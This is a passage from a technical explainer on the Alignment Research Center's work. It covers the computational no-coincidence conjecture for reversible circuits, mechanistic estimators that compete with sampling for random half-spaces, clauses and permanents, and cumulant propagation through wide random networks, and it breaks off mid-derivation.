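ARC therefore turned to reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. ARC suggested building random circuits with n² layers. Each layer randomly groups the bits into threes and passes each group through a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

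The coincidence, which can be called property Z, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffles inputs like a random permutation, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this probability is about one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this design, so not even one should have property Z by chance. Yet some do, and the simplest of these flips every bit, which turns the zeros at the end into ones.

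The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of its input, which reads a circuit and some advice π and meets two conditions:

- for every reversible circuit with property Z, there is advice of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack property Z. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. By the calculation above, it has about a 37% chance of having property Z. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, but it may be unable to tell which ones do. It can accept them all, because very few random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

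This allowance makes the conjecture much weaker than it looks. If V could never accept a circuit without property Z, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. For any formula with n variables, one can build a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits unless its first n bits satisfy the formula. This circuit has property Z exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A perfect verifier would therefore have to determine whether the formula is satisfiable, but V can accept any circuit with this unusual design.

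Scrambled circuits are not an obvious counterexample either. If someone starts with a circuit that has a short proof of property Z and scrambles it, π can contain the original circuit, the proof and the random choices used to scramble it. V can then repeat the scrambling and compare the result with the circuit it was given. Someone who saw only the scrambled circuit might never find this advice, but the conjecture requires only that it exist.

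### Reasons for and against

The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. Gowers conjectured that no efficient observer could tell the two apart if the circuits were deep enough. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes this conjecture as wide open. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. ARC's conjecture requires only that property Z be rare. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, point out that this weaker claim follows from a 2025 theorem by Gay and colleagues on the near-independence of the circuits' outputs.

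The direct evidence for the conjecture comes from much simpler cases. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reported experiments on small reversible circuits with property Z, where the reason for the property was obvious from the circuit. These experiments are weak evidence about large circuits, where a reason could be much harder to see.

ARC has also proved a similar statement about graphs. The graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined at random with probability about 1/√n. Such a graph will have around n^1.5 triangles, give or take n^0.75. If a graph has so many more that chance would not produce the excess in any graph of that size, a verifier given short advice can detect this in time proportional to the number of edges. Almost no random graph has advice that the verifier would accept. But ARC found the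 reason for the result uninteresting, and moved to circuits because graphs were too simple.

One critic in the same discussion cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that some facts have no explanation shorter than the computation that confirms them. For example, there may be no deeper reason that a particular simple program stops after exactly 100 steps. ARC replied that such facts are not surprising enough to need a reason. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Property Z, however, is so unlikely that luck should not produce it in any circuit. This reply addresses the example of the program, but it doesn't show that the reason for a coincidence too unlikely to be luck is always short enough to write down.

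ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* leans the same way. It proves that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. The proof translates each circuit into a second one, which lacks property Z exactly when V wrongly accepted the original. A new verifier accepts a circuit only if V accepts both the circuit and its translation. Every circuit with property Z still passes. The extra assumption is that V rejects the translations of at least a fixed share of the wrongly accepted circuits. Repeating the process reduces the 1% error rate to any level above zero, although the computation required rises steeply. The stronger version is harder to believe, which counts somewhat against the original conjecture, but the paper concedes that the extra assumption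 might be wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture by December 2026, and either would be very difficult. A refutation would imply NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. A family of circuits with a proof that they all have property Z would not be enough, because the proof could serve as the advice. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every verifier misses something. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, even if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property Z by sheer luck.

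### From circuits to neural networks

A trained network's low error on its training data resembles property Z, because a network with random weights would almost never achieve it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes some structure in the weights must explain it. ARC wrote that it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false. Dunbar and Aaronson would take the conjecture's truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and its falsity as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models should be expected to contain them.

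The second inference seems too strong. If the conjecture is false, every verifier misses some circuits with property Z, but these could be so rare that training would never produce one. Even if the conjecture is true, most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problem would remain unsolved, since researchers would still need a way to find the advice and use it to estimate a failure rate. In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in identifying structure and giving it to an estimator. He said that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

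Dunbar and Aaronson tried to bring the conjecture closer to AI by replacing reversible circuits with wide random networks. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that deep, wide networks have this property only if the activation function, the fixed function applied to each neuron, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, meets this condition. ReLU is never negative, so its average is above zero, and it meets the condition only after that average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.4, is subtracted.

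To see why, take two inputs whose values at some layer are uncorrelated over random draws of the weights. In a very wide network those values are nearly Gaussian, so they are also nearly independent. If σ is the activation function and z is a standard Gaussian variable, their correlation at the next layer is

E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²].

This correlation is zero only if σ averages zero. For ReLU it is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after a second layer and 0.60 after a third, and continues towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network responds to most inputs in nearly the same way. With the shifted ReLU, each layer multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73, so the correlation shrinks towards zero.

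Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. They take no position on whether this version is true.

The sizes in their statement seem to need adjusting. A given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of the 2ⁿ inputs will do so. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, and so would have the property by chance. V would have to accept all of them, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of random networks. If only the first n/2 outputs had to be negative, about 2^(n/2) inputs would be expected to meet the requirement, and a network where none did would be as surprising as intended.

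The proof of independence is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits. It relies on an approximation for wide networks, and it shows only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially with width, whereas the dependence for reversible circuits is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson say that getting dependence that small might require exponentially wide networks.

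## Random half-spaces, logical formulas and matrix permanents

The Alignment Research Center's first mechanistic algorithms that could compete with sampling were for functions much simpler than deep circuits. Each function is a product of k random factors of the same kind, and the task is to estimate its average. In 2025 the center said it had solved three such problems, which concern half-spaces, logical formulas and matrix permanents, though it later described one as trivial.

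### Averages of random products

A flat boundary through the origin with normal vector v has on one side the half-space of points x in n-dimensional space where v·x ≥ 0. The half-space problem is to find the probability that a random direction x lies in all k half-spaces defined by k random normal vectors.

The one-layer network ReLU(Wx) outputs all zeros exactly when every row of W has an inner product with x of at most zero. Since x and −x are equally likely, the probability of this is also the probability that x lies in all the half-spaces whose normals are the rows of W.

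Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), write all three problems as the average over x of

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x).

- For half-spaces, cᵢ is a random normal, x is a random direction, and F is 1 if cᵢ·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.
- For logical formulas, cᵢ is a random clause, x is a random assignment of true and false to the variables, and F is 1 if x satisfies the clause.
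- For permanents, cᵢ is row i of a random n × n matrix, x is a random ordering of the columns, and F is the entry of row i in the column that x pairs with it.

The distribution of the factors is symmetric, with no preferred direction, variable or column. As with random networks, there are no learned parameters, so there is no advice. The estimator receives only c, which specifies the particular normals, clauses or matrix.

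ARC's researchers chose random problems partly because they are hard enough to require new methods but easy enough to solve. They also regard random networks as the base case for any theory of trained ones.

### Two half-spaces

A random direction lies in any one half-space with probability 1/2, so the presumption of independence gives a probability of 0.25 that it lies in both of two half-spaces. But if their unit normals v₁ and v₂ have a correlation v₁·v₂ of 0.5, the normals point in similar directions, so the half-spaces overlap more and the true probability is above 0.25.

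Only the direction of x matters, so x can be a list of independent standard Gaussians. Let h₁(x) be 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside it, and define h₂ in the same way for the second. The straight-line function closest to h₁ in average squared error is

h₁(x) ≈ 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging over x gives

0.25 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π) = 0.25 + 0.5/(2π) ≈ 0.330.

The exact answer is 1/3. Normals with a correlation of 0.5 are 60° apart, so the two half-spaces share a 120° wedge, a third of the full circle. The straight-line approximation removes about 96% of the error in the estimate that assumes independence.

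Adding terms in higher powers of the correlation ρ improves the approximation to h₁. The next term is ρ³/(12π), from a series that Wu and colleagues use for pairs of Gaussian variables, and it raises the estimate to 0.3329.

In high dimensions each correlation is small, typically about 1/√n, but there are many pairs. Ten random half-spaces in 100 dimensions have 45 pairs of normals, with correlations of around ±0.1. To first order, these correlations typically move the answer about 40% above or below 2⁻¹⁰, the estimate that assumes independence.

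### Adding one half-space at a time

With more than two half-spaces, the algorithm uses the same approximation repeatedly.

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by hₜ, the function for the next half-space.
3. Replace the result, which is no longer a polynomial, with the closest polynomial of degree at most d.
4. After all k half-spaces, return the exact average of the final polynomial.

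ARC calls this a deduction–projection estimator. Step 2 is the deduction, which is exact, and step 3 is the projection, which keeps the calculation from growing too large. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern.

To compete with 1/ε² samples in n dimensions, ARC uses polynomials of degree d, where d is the largest whole number for which n^d ≤ 1/ε². With 1,000 dimensions and a million samples, d is 2.

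This is enough because the remaining half-spaces are random. Let g be the product of the factors so far and f the product of the rest. The final answer is the average of f × g, so simplifying g causes error only if f is correlated with what the projection discards. The remaining normals favour no direction, so f is on average spread evenly over all the independent polynomials of a given degree. There are about n^j/j! of these for degree j, so f can't be strongly correlated with any one of them. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* expresses this through the eigenvalues of a matrix-like object that describes f. The largest eigenvalue among the discarded polynomials limits the error.

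The lowest discarded degree is d + 1, and n^(d+1) is greater than 1/ε². One projection therefore adds a squared error of at most about ε² times the product of the average squares of f and g, up to a factor that depends only on d. If g contains i half-spaces, those averages are roughly 2^−(k−i) and 2^−i, so their product is roughly 2^−k. Sampling has a squared error of about ε² × 2^−k, so the error from a projection is on the same scale.

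### Making the projection fast enough

Sampling takes time proportional to kn/ε², which leaves about n/ε² operations for each half-space. Linear regression, the obvious way to find the closest polynomial, is too slow. A polynomial of degree d in n variables can have on the order of 1/ε² coefficients, and regression has to account for the overlap between every pair of terms. This requires multiplying a 1/ε² × 1/ε² matrix by a vector, which takes about 1/ε⁴ operations. In the example with 1,000 dimensions and a million samples, regression would need about 10¹² operations per half-space, compared with 10⁹ for sampling.

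The overlaps come from writing polynomials in ordinary powers. Since x₁² averages 1 for a standard Gaussian, the constant closest to it is 1, so deleting the x₁² term from a polynomial would also require changing its constant term. Hermite polynomials avoid this because any two of them are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. The first few in one variable are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. When a polynomial is written in this basis, deleting the terms above degree d leaves the closest polynomial of degree d, without any matrix multiplication. Its average is its constant term, since every other Hermite polynomial averages zero.

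Multiplying by hₜ also takes little computation, because hₜ depends on x only through vₜ·x. If we rotate the coordinates so that vₜ lies along the first axis, multiplication changes only the part of each term that involves the first coordinate. Each coefficient then affects at most d + 1 of the coefficients that the algorithm keeps.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the total running time as O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²) and notes that this is too slow only if 1/ε exceeds 2^√n. In 1,000 dimensions, sampling would need about 10¹⁹ runs to reach that tolerance. For more ordinary tolerances, the running time grows more slowly with n than sampling's does, although the formula omits constant factors that could matter in practice.

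There is little evidence of how well the algorithm performs in practice. ARC said in a 2025 post that it competes with sampling "in theory and in practice", and in the 2026 post that it roughly matches or outperforms sampling up to logarithmic factors. Neither post gives measured errors or running times, so it is unclear how large n must be before the method is worth using.

### Random clauses

The same approach works for logical formulas. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, a clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is exactly equal to the polynomial

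7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/8 − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/8 + x₁x₂x₃/8.

A second clause that shares only x₁ with the first has a similar polynomial. If the clauses were independent, a random assignment would satisfy both with probability (7/8)² = 49/64. If both clauses contain x₁ unnegated, the product of their x₁/8 terms adds 1/64, so the true probability is 50/64. If one of them contains "not x₁" instead, the product subtracts 1/64 and the probability is 48/64. Multiplying more clauses together raises the degree of the product, so the estimator again has to project.

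ARC has two algorithms for random formulas with three variables per clause. One comes from a general framework for symmetric random functions, which uses the theory of Gelfand pairs, a branch of algebra, to make the eigenvalue problem easier to solve. The other, by Mike Winer, simulates random walks. It applies when each factor has only a few non-zero coefficients (a three-variable clause has eight). It needs less randomness than the first because only the signs of the coefficients must be random, while their sizes can be arbitrary. This makes it a small step towards handling the worst case.

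Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak standard here too when satisfying assignments are rare. A random formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses has, on average, only about 2,800 satisfying assignments out of 10¹⁵, so an estimator can match a million samples by returning zero.

Computer scientists who count solutions usually want an answer within a small percentage of the truth, which requires conditions on the formula. *Approximate Counting in Local Lemma Regimes* (2025) describes algorithms that require long clauses, each sharing variables with few others. Random formulas don't easily meet this condition, because as n grows there is no fixed limit on how many clauses a single clause can overlap with. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes algorithms that use the formula's randomness to handle many more clauses per variable. ARC's result does not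 compete with this work, because it drops the requirement of percentage accuracy and instead requires the estimator to be mechanistic.

### Permanents

The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, each of which takes one entry from every row and no two from the same column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Leslie Valiant proved that computing permanents exactly is hard, so researchers have studied approximations, for example in Barvinok's *Approximating permanents and hafnians* (2017). ARC estimates the permanent divided by n!, which is the average product over random orderings of the columns.

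The 2025 announcement covered matrices whose entries are −1 or 1 with equal probability. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center wrote that matching the accuracy of sampling on these matrices is trivial. Each of the n! products averages zero over random matrices, and any two are uncorrelated because they differ in some entry, which is as likely to be −1 as 1. Guessing zero for the average product therefore has a mean squared error of 1/n!, while sampling m orderings has an error of about 1/m. For a 20 × 20 matrix, sampling would need around 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings to be as accurate as the guess. The average of the Liouville function is easy to estimate for the same reason.

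Matrices of 0s and 1s are harder. If each entry is 1 half the time, a product equals 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and products that share entries tend to equal 1 together. A good estimate must account for where the 1s fall in the particular matrix. The problem's symmetry does not quite fit the theory of Gelfand pairs, and ARC's algorithm for it is "further behind" sampling.

Plain sampling is also a weak baseline here, because in a 40 × 40 matrix only about one ordering in 10¹² gives a product of 1. Harviainen, Röyskö and Koivisto developed a much more refined random method for matrices without negative entries. It breaks the matrix into smaller problems and uses upper bounds on their permanents to decide which candidate orderings to reject. In their experiments it outperformed both a simpler version of the same idea and a related method from 2019. The matching sampling principle should extend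 to methods like this, because a sampling algorithm is a function of random bits and so counts as an architecture. ARC's results on random products are compared only with plain sampling, which is easier to match, and even that standard has not been met for the 0–1 permanent.

### Less symmetric half-spaces

The half-space algorithm relies heavily on the normals favouring no direction. ARC believes it can also handle, apart from some details, normals from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, where a and b are numbers and I is the identity matrix. This distribution singles out the direction of μ but treats all directions perpendicular to it alike. ARC has no general solution for an arbitrary covariance matrix, which could treat every direction differently.

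The case of learned half-spaces is also unsolved. If training adjusts the normals together to reduce some loss, the later normals are no longer random given the earlier ones. The product of the remaining factors could then be concentrated on exactly the polynomials the projection discards. A second algorithm might monitor the training and record advice that prevents this, but ARC does not know whether such advice is necessary in a setting this simple.

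## Wide random networks: estimating the average output without running the model

The half-space algorithm handles a product of simple functions of the same input. In a deep network, each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as input, so an estimator has to describe how the values in one layer vary together before it can move to the next. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published an algorithm that does this for random networks with several layers. It never runs the network on an input, and on wide, shallow networks it needs much less computation than sampling for the same accuracy.

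### The task

The network is a random ReLU network of the kind described earlier, with n inputs, L hidden layers of width n, and n outputs. Its weights have variance 2/n, and its inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator receives all the weights and must return the average of each output over random inputs.

This average is over the inputs to one particular network. Most of the theory of wide random networks describes how the output for a fixed input varies over random weights. The average over weights is always 0, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. But in a particular wide network with one hidden layer, an output's average over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. Guessing zero would therefore be badly wrong here, although it was enough to match sampling on the permanents of sign matrices.

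Running the network once takes about n² multiplications per layer. Reaching a mean squared error of about ε² by sampling takes 1/ε² runs, so for a fixed number of layers the total number of multiplications is proportional to n²/ε².

### Cumulants

The algorithm describes each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of a pair is their covariance. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z, written κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of the average of XYZ that means and covariances don't account for:

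E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. The average of a product is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups, and each term in the sum comes from multiplying the cumulants of the groups. A variable can appear more than once in a cumulant. For example, κ(X, X) is the variance of X, and κ(X, X, X) is the average cubed deviation of X from its mean, which is positive if X has a long upper tail.

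Every cumulant of a Gaussian above the second is zero. In a wide network, the input to each neuron is a weighted sum of many values, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian, so a few low-order cumulants should describe these inputs well.

Setting the remaining cumulants to zero works on wide random networks because their higher cumulants are small. It is not safe in general, since Christiano and colleagues found that it can give negative estimates for circuits.

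### From one layer to the next

The algorithm starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and all other cumulants equal to 0. It then alternates between two steps until it reaches the output.

The linear step multiplies by the weight matrix W and is exact. If the values in a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by W gives means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. The third-order cumulants form an n × n × n array, which the algorithm multiplies by W along each of its three directions. Multiplying the order-r cumulants this way takes about n^(r+1) operations, so in wide networks the linear step takes more computation than any other part of the algorithm.

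The ReLU step requires an approximation. If a neuron's input z were exactly Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) would be

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Wright, Nakahira and Moura, in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), trace this formula in the neural network literature to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton.

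When z is not quite Gaussian, the algorithm adds corrections based on a Hermite expansion, which writes ReLU as a sum of the Hermite polynomials used for half-spaces, rescaled to fit the mean and variance of z. The leading correction is h₃κ₃/3!, where κ₃ is the third cumulant of z and h₃ is the coefficient for the third Hermite polynomial. For ReLU,

h₃ = −(μ/σ³)φ(μ/σ).

To see how much this helps in a small case, let z = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and suppose we want the mean of ReLU(z).

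1. ReLU(x₁) has mean 0.399, variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326, and so does ReLU(x₂).
2. Cumulants of independent variables add, so z has mean 0.798, variance 0.682 and third cumulant 0.653. Its standard deviation is 0.826.
3. The Gaussian formula gives 0.798 × 0.833 + 0.826 × 0.250 = 0.871.
4. The coefficient h₃ is −0.355, so the correction is 0.653 × (−0.355)/6 = −0.039. This reduces the estimate to 0.833.

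The true answer is 0.798, because z is never negative and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The Gaussian approximation is too high because a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be negative about 17% of the time, and ReLU would raise those values to zero. Including the third cumulant, which reflects z's long tail above its mean and short tail below, removes about half the error.

The remaining error is large because z is a sum of only two terms. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values with random positive and negative weights. Each weight is about 1/√n in size, so each value contributes about n^(−3/2) to the third cumulant. The n contributions partly cancel, leaving a total of about 1/n.

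### Which cumulants to keep

The algorithm has a setting K, the highest order of cumulant that it tracks in full. To choose which cumulants it could ignore, Wu and colleagues worked out how large each kind is in a random network. For the values entering a ReLU layer, the average squared sizes are at most of the following orders:

- means and variances stay constant as the width grows;
- covariances between different neurons have squared size 1/n;
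- third-order cumulants have squared size 1/n²;
- fourth-order cumulants in which the neurons pair up, such as κ(z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂), also have squared size 1/n²;
- other fourth-order cumulants have squared size 1/n³.

The algorithm can drop anything whose squared size is 1/n^K or less and still reach a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. With K = 2, it keeps the means, variances and covariances. With K = 3, it must also keep the third-order cumulants and partly account for the fourth-order pairs, which are equally large.

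There are about n² of these pairs, but the algorithm only needs their sum. The sum is enough because the next layer's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the differences between pairs largely average out. For the same reason, with K = 1 the algorithm tracks the average variance of a layer instead of each neuron's variance.

Cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once cause another difficulty. Wright and colleagues derived a series for the covariance of two neurons after an activation function. If z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the series for ReLU begins

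Cov(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)) = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

At width 256, the correlation between two different neurons in the first layer typically has a magnitude of about 1/16. When it is positive, the term ρ/4 alone gives 98% of the covariance, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider. But the variance of ReLU(z₁) is the same series with ρ = 1, so using only the first term gives 0.25 at any width, about a quarter less than the true variance of 0.341.

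The solution is to calculate the variance directly. The average of ReLU(z₁)² is exactly 1/2, and subtracting the squared mean gives 0.341. The algorithm does the same at higher orders by treating the square of a repeated value as a new variable. If a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of two neurons, then

κ(a₁, a₁, a₂) = Cov(a₁², a₂) − 2E[a₁]Cov(a₁, a₂),

and the right-hand side contains no covariance of a neuron with itself. Wu and colleagues call cumulants of powers, such as Cov(a₁², a₂), power cumulants.

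When they tested the algorithm without power cumulants or the extra sum, its mean squared error stopped shrinking as the network became wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, says that the researchers discovered these details only because their goal was to outperform sampling. This is some evidence in favour of the new benchmark.

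In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026), Kuang and Lin calculate the covariances between different neurons exactly, without cutting the series short. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, this would make very little difference on wide random networks, because ignoring third-order cumulants causes a larger error than cutting the series short.

### Reducing the cost

With K = 3, the linear step on the full n × n × n array takes about n⁴ operations. Wu and colleagues reduce this by storing the array as a sum of J terms, each the product of three vectors. Multiplying the array by W then only requires multiplying these vectors by W, which takes about n²J operations. For a fixed number of layers, J is proportional to n, so the step takes about n³ operations.

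This factorised version returns exactly the same estimate as the basic version. When K is at least 3, it reduces the computation required from order n^(K+1) to order n^K.

### The theorem

The main theorem states that, for random networks of increasing width, an estimator can achieve a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²). Sampling takes n²/ε², so the estimator is faster by a factor of n. As in the other average-case results, the error is averaged over random weights. The theorem has three conditions:

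- the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows;
- ε² is at most of order 1/n², but shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n;
- the activation functions are polynomials.

The case ε² = 1/n² shows where the factor of n comes from. Sampling needs n² runs of about n² operations each, or n⁴ in total, while the algorithm can use K = 2, which takes n³. If the required error is slightly smaller, the algorithm needs K = 3. The basic version then takes n⁴ operations and loses its advantage, but the factorised version still takes n³. When ε is larger than the theorem allows, Wu and colleagues prove only that their method matches sampling.

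ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover the networks in the main experiments. The series of corrections is finite for a polynomial but infinite for ReLU, and Wu and colleagues do not expect the infinite series to converge at any fixed width. They still expect the sum of a fixed number of terms to become more accurate as the width grows, as happens with similar series in statistics. A proof would also have to deal with neurons whose input variance is close to zero, because the Hermite coefficients of ReLU can become extremely large for them. The experiments suggest that the result nevertheless holds for ReLU.

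For polynomial activations and a fixed number of layers, the theorem more than meets the average-case version of the matching sampling principle at the tolerances it covers. But the principle requires an estimator to match sampling at every budget, including on a network of fixed width as the budget grows without limit. Sampling becomes arbitrarily accurate in that limit, while cumulant propagation might not, because increasing K on a narrow network can make its estimates worse. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks as an open problem.

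### Results at realistic widths

The theorem doesn't give the width at which the method starts to beat sampling, so Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. For each setting, they averaged the squared error over all the outputs and five random networks. They got the correct answers by sampling, with about 17 billion runs per network. They divided every error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N.

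They measured computation in FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations). The table gives approximate FLOP counts at width 256 with four hidden layers, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last column shows how many times one could run the network with the FLOPs used by the less demanding version.

| K | Basic version (FLOPs) | Factorised version (FLOPs) | Equivalent runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
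| 1 | 1.1 million | Same | 2 |
| 2 | 480 million | Same | 730 |
| 3 | 57 billion | 11 billion | 16,000 |
| 4 | 9.3 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 3.2 million |

Factorising reduces the computation by a factor of about five here, far less than the factor of 256 expected from the width alone, because the factorised version does more computation for each entry it stores. An augmented version also tracks part of the cumulants of order K + 1, which reduces the error but requires more computation, about 22 trillion FLOPs for K = 4.

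With four hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The factorised versions typically outperformed it by a factor of 10 to 100, and in some cases the method reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With only one hidden layer, the algorithm is exact because the inputs to the hidden neurons are exactly Gaussian.

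Wu and colleagues also compared their method with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10, so their method's advantage does not depend on an unusually weak baseline.

At large widths the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K, as the theory predicts. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) and tanh. For these, the researchers estimated each one-dimensional average by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points. They acknowledge that this is arguably not mechanistic, since it infers an average from sampled values, though they sample only the activation function, not the network.

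The method performs worse than sampling in several situations. It does poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, where a higher K can increase the error. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the factorised versions perform worse than sampling once K reaches 4.

The method also often loses to sampling when the measure is elapsed time instead of FLOPs. On Nvidia B200 processors it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse. Most of the time went on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had written inefficiently in Python. The program also calculated many identical entries more than once. For instance, κ(z₁, z₂, z₃) is the same in any order, but the program stored all six versions. The FLOP counts leave out this repeated work, so they understate how much computation the program did.

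Wu and colleagues expect further engineering to close most of the gap. This is plausible for the repeated work, because the savings from symmetry are well understood. But until someone writes the faster program, the hundredfold saving is only in the number of operations, and sampling will often produce an answer sooner.

### Why depth is a problem

The number of layers does not affect the error of sampling, because a run of the network is exact however deep the network is. Cumulant propagation makes a small error at every layer and carries it forward. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most

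c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. They have a rough argument for this but no proof. At width 256, the measured errors grew roughly in proportion to L^K once L was large.

The compute required also grows with depth. It is proportional to L for sampling and the basic version, but grows as L² for the factorised version, which adds vectors at every layer and must process all of them in each later layer. With K = 3, it adds 6n terms per layer. At width 256, the paper's formulas imply that the factorised version with K = 3 starts to need more compute than the basic version at roughly 27 hidden layers.

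These two effects explain the poor result with eight hidden layers. With K = 4, going from four layers to eight multiplies the conjectured error by 2⁴ = 16 and roughly doubles the method's compute relative to sampling. Together they reduce the method's advantage by a factor of about 32, enough to eliminate most or all of an advantage of 10 to 100. A wider network would restore the advantage, because the error depends on L/n.

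A related calculation shows the importance of L/n. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that in random ReLU networks with a fixed input and random weights, the fourth cumulant κ(x, x, y, y) of two neurons after ℓ layers is (1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1, which is close to 5ℓ/n when that number is small. At width 256 this is about 0.08 after four layers. If the depth equals the width and both are large, it is about 147, so a Gaussian is no longer a reasonable starting point. This calculation averages over weights, whereas ARC's problem averages over inputs, so it does not give the error of ARC's algorithm. But it suggests that departures from a Gaussian grow with depth and shrink with width.

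ARC lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem. Suppose the depth L is always a tenth of the width n. If the conjectured formula is accurate and we ignore its constants, raising K by one reduces the error by a factor of 10 at any width, but multiplies the computation by about n. Sampling needs only ten times as much computation for the same improvement, so it is more efficient once the network is wide enough. Raising K is much more worthwhile when the number of layers is fixed, because each increase of one reduces the error by a factor of n/L, which grows with the width.

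Wu and colleagues believe that a method exists whose error does not grow with depth, but they have not found one. Keeping more cumulants of the same kind does not seem to be enough. A better method would probably need to describe the values in each layer without treating them as a Gaussian plus small corrections.

### Training a network on the estimate

The estimate varies smoothly enough with the weights that a computer can calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect it. Developers could therefore train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce an estimated loss, without running it on any training examples. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. ARC is mainly interested in using it to train against catastrophes too rare to occur during training. The paper also finds that the method's advantage over sampling is greater for rare outputs than for average ones.

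The researchers tried a simple version called mechanistic distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8. Both had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

For a teacher output A and the corresponding student output B, this average is

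E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

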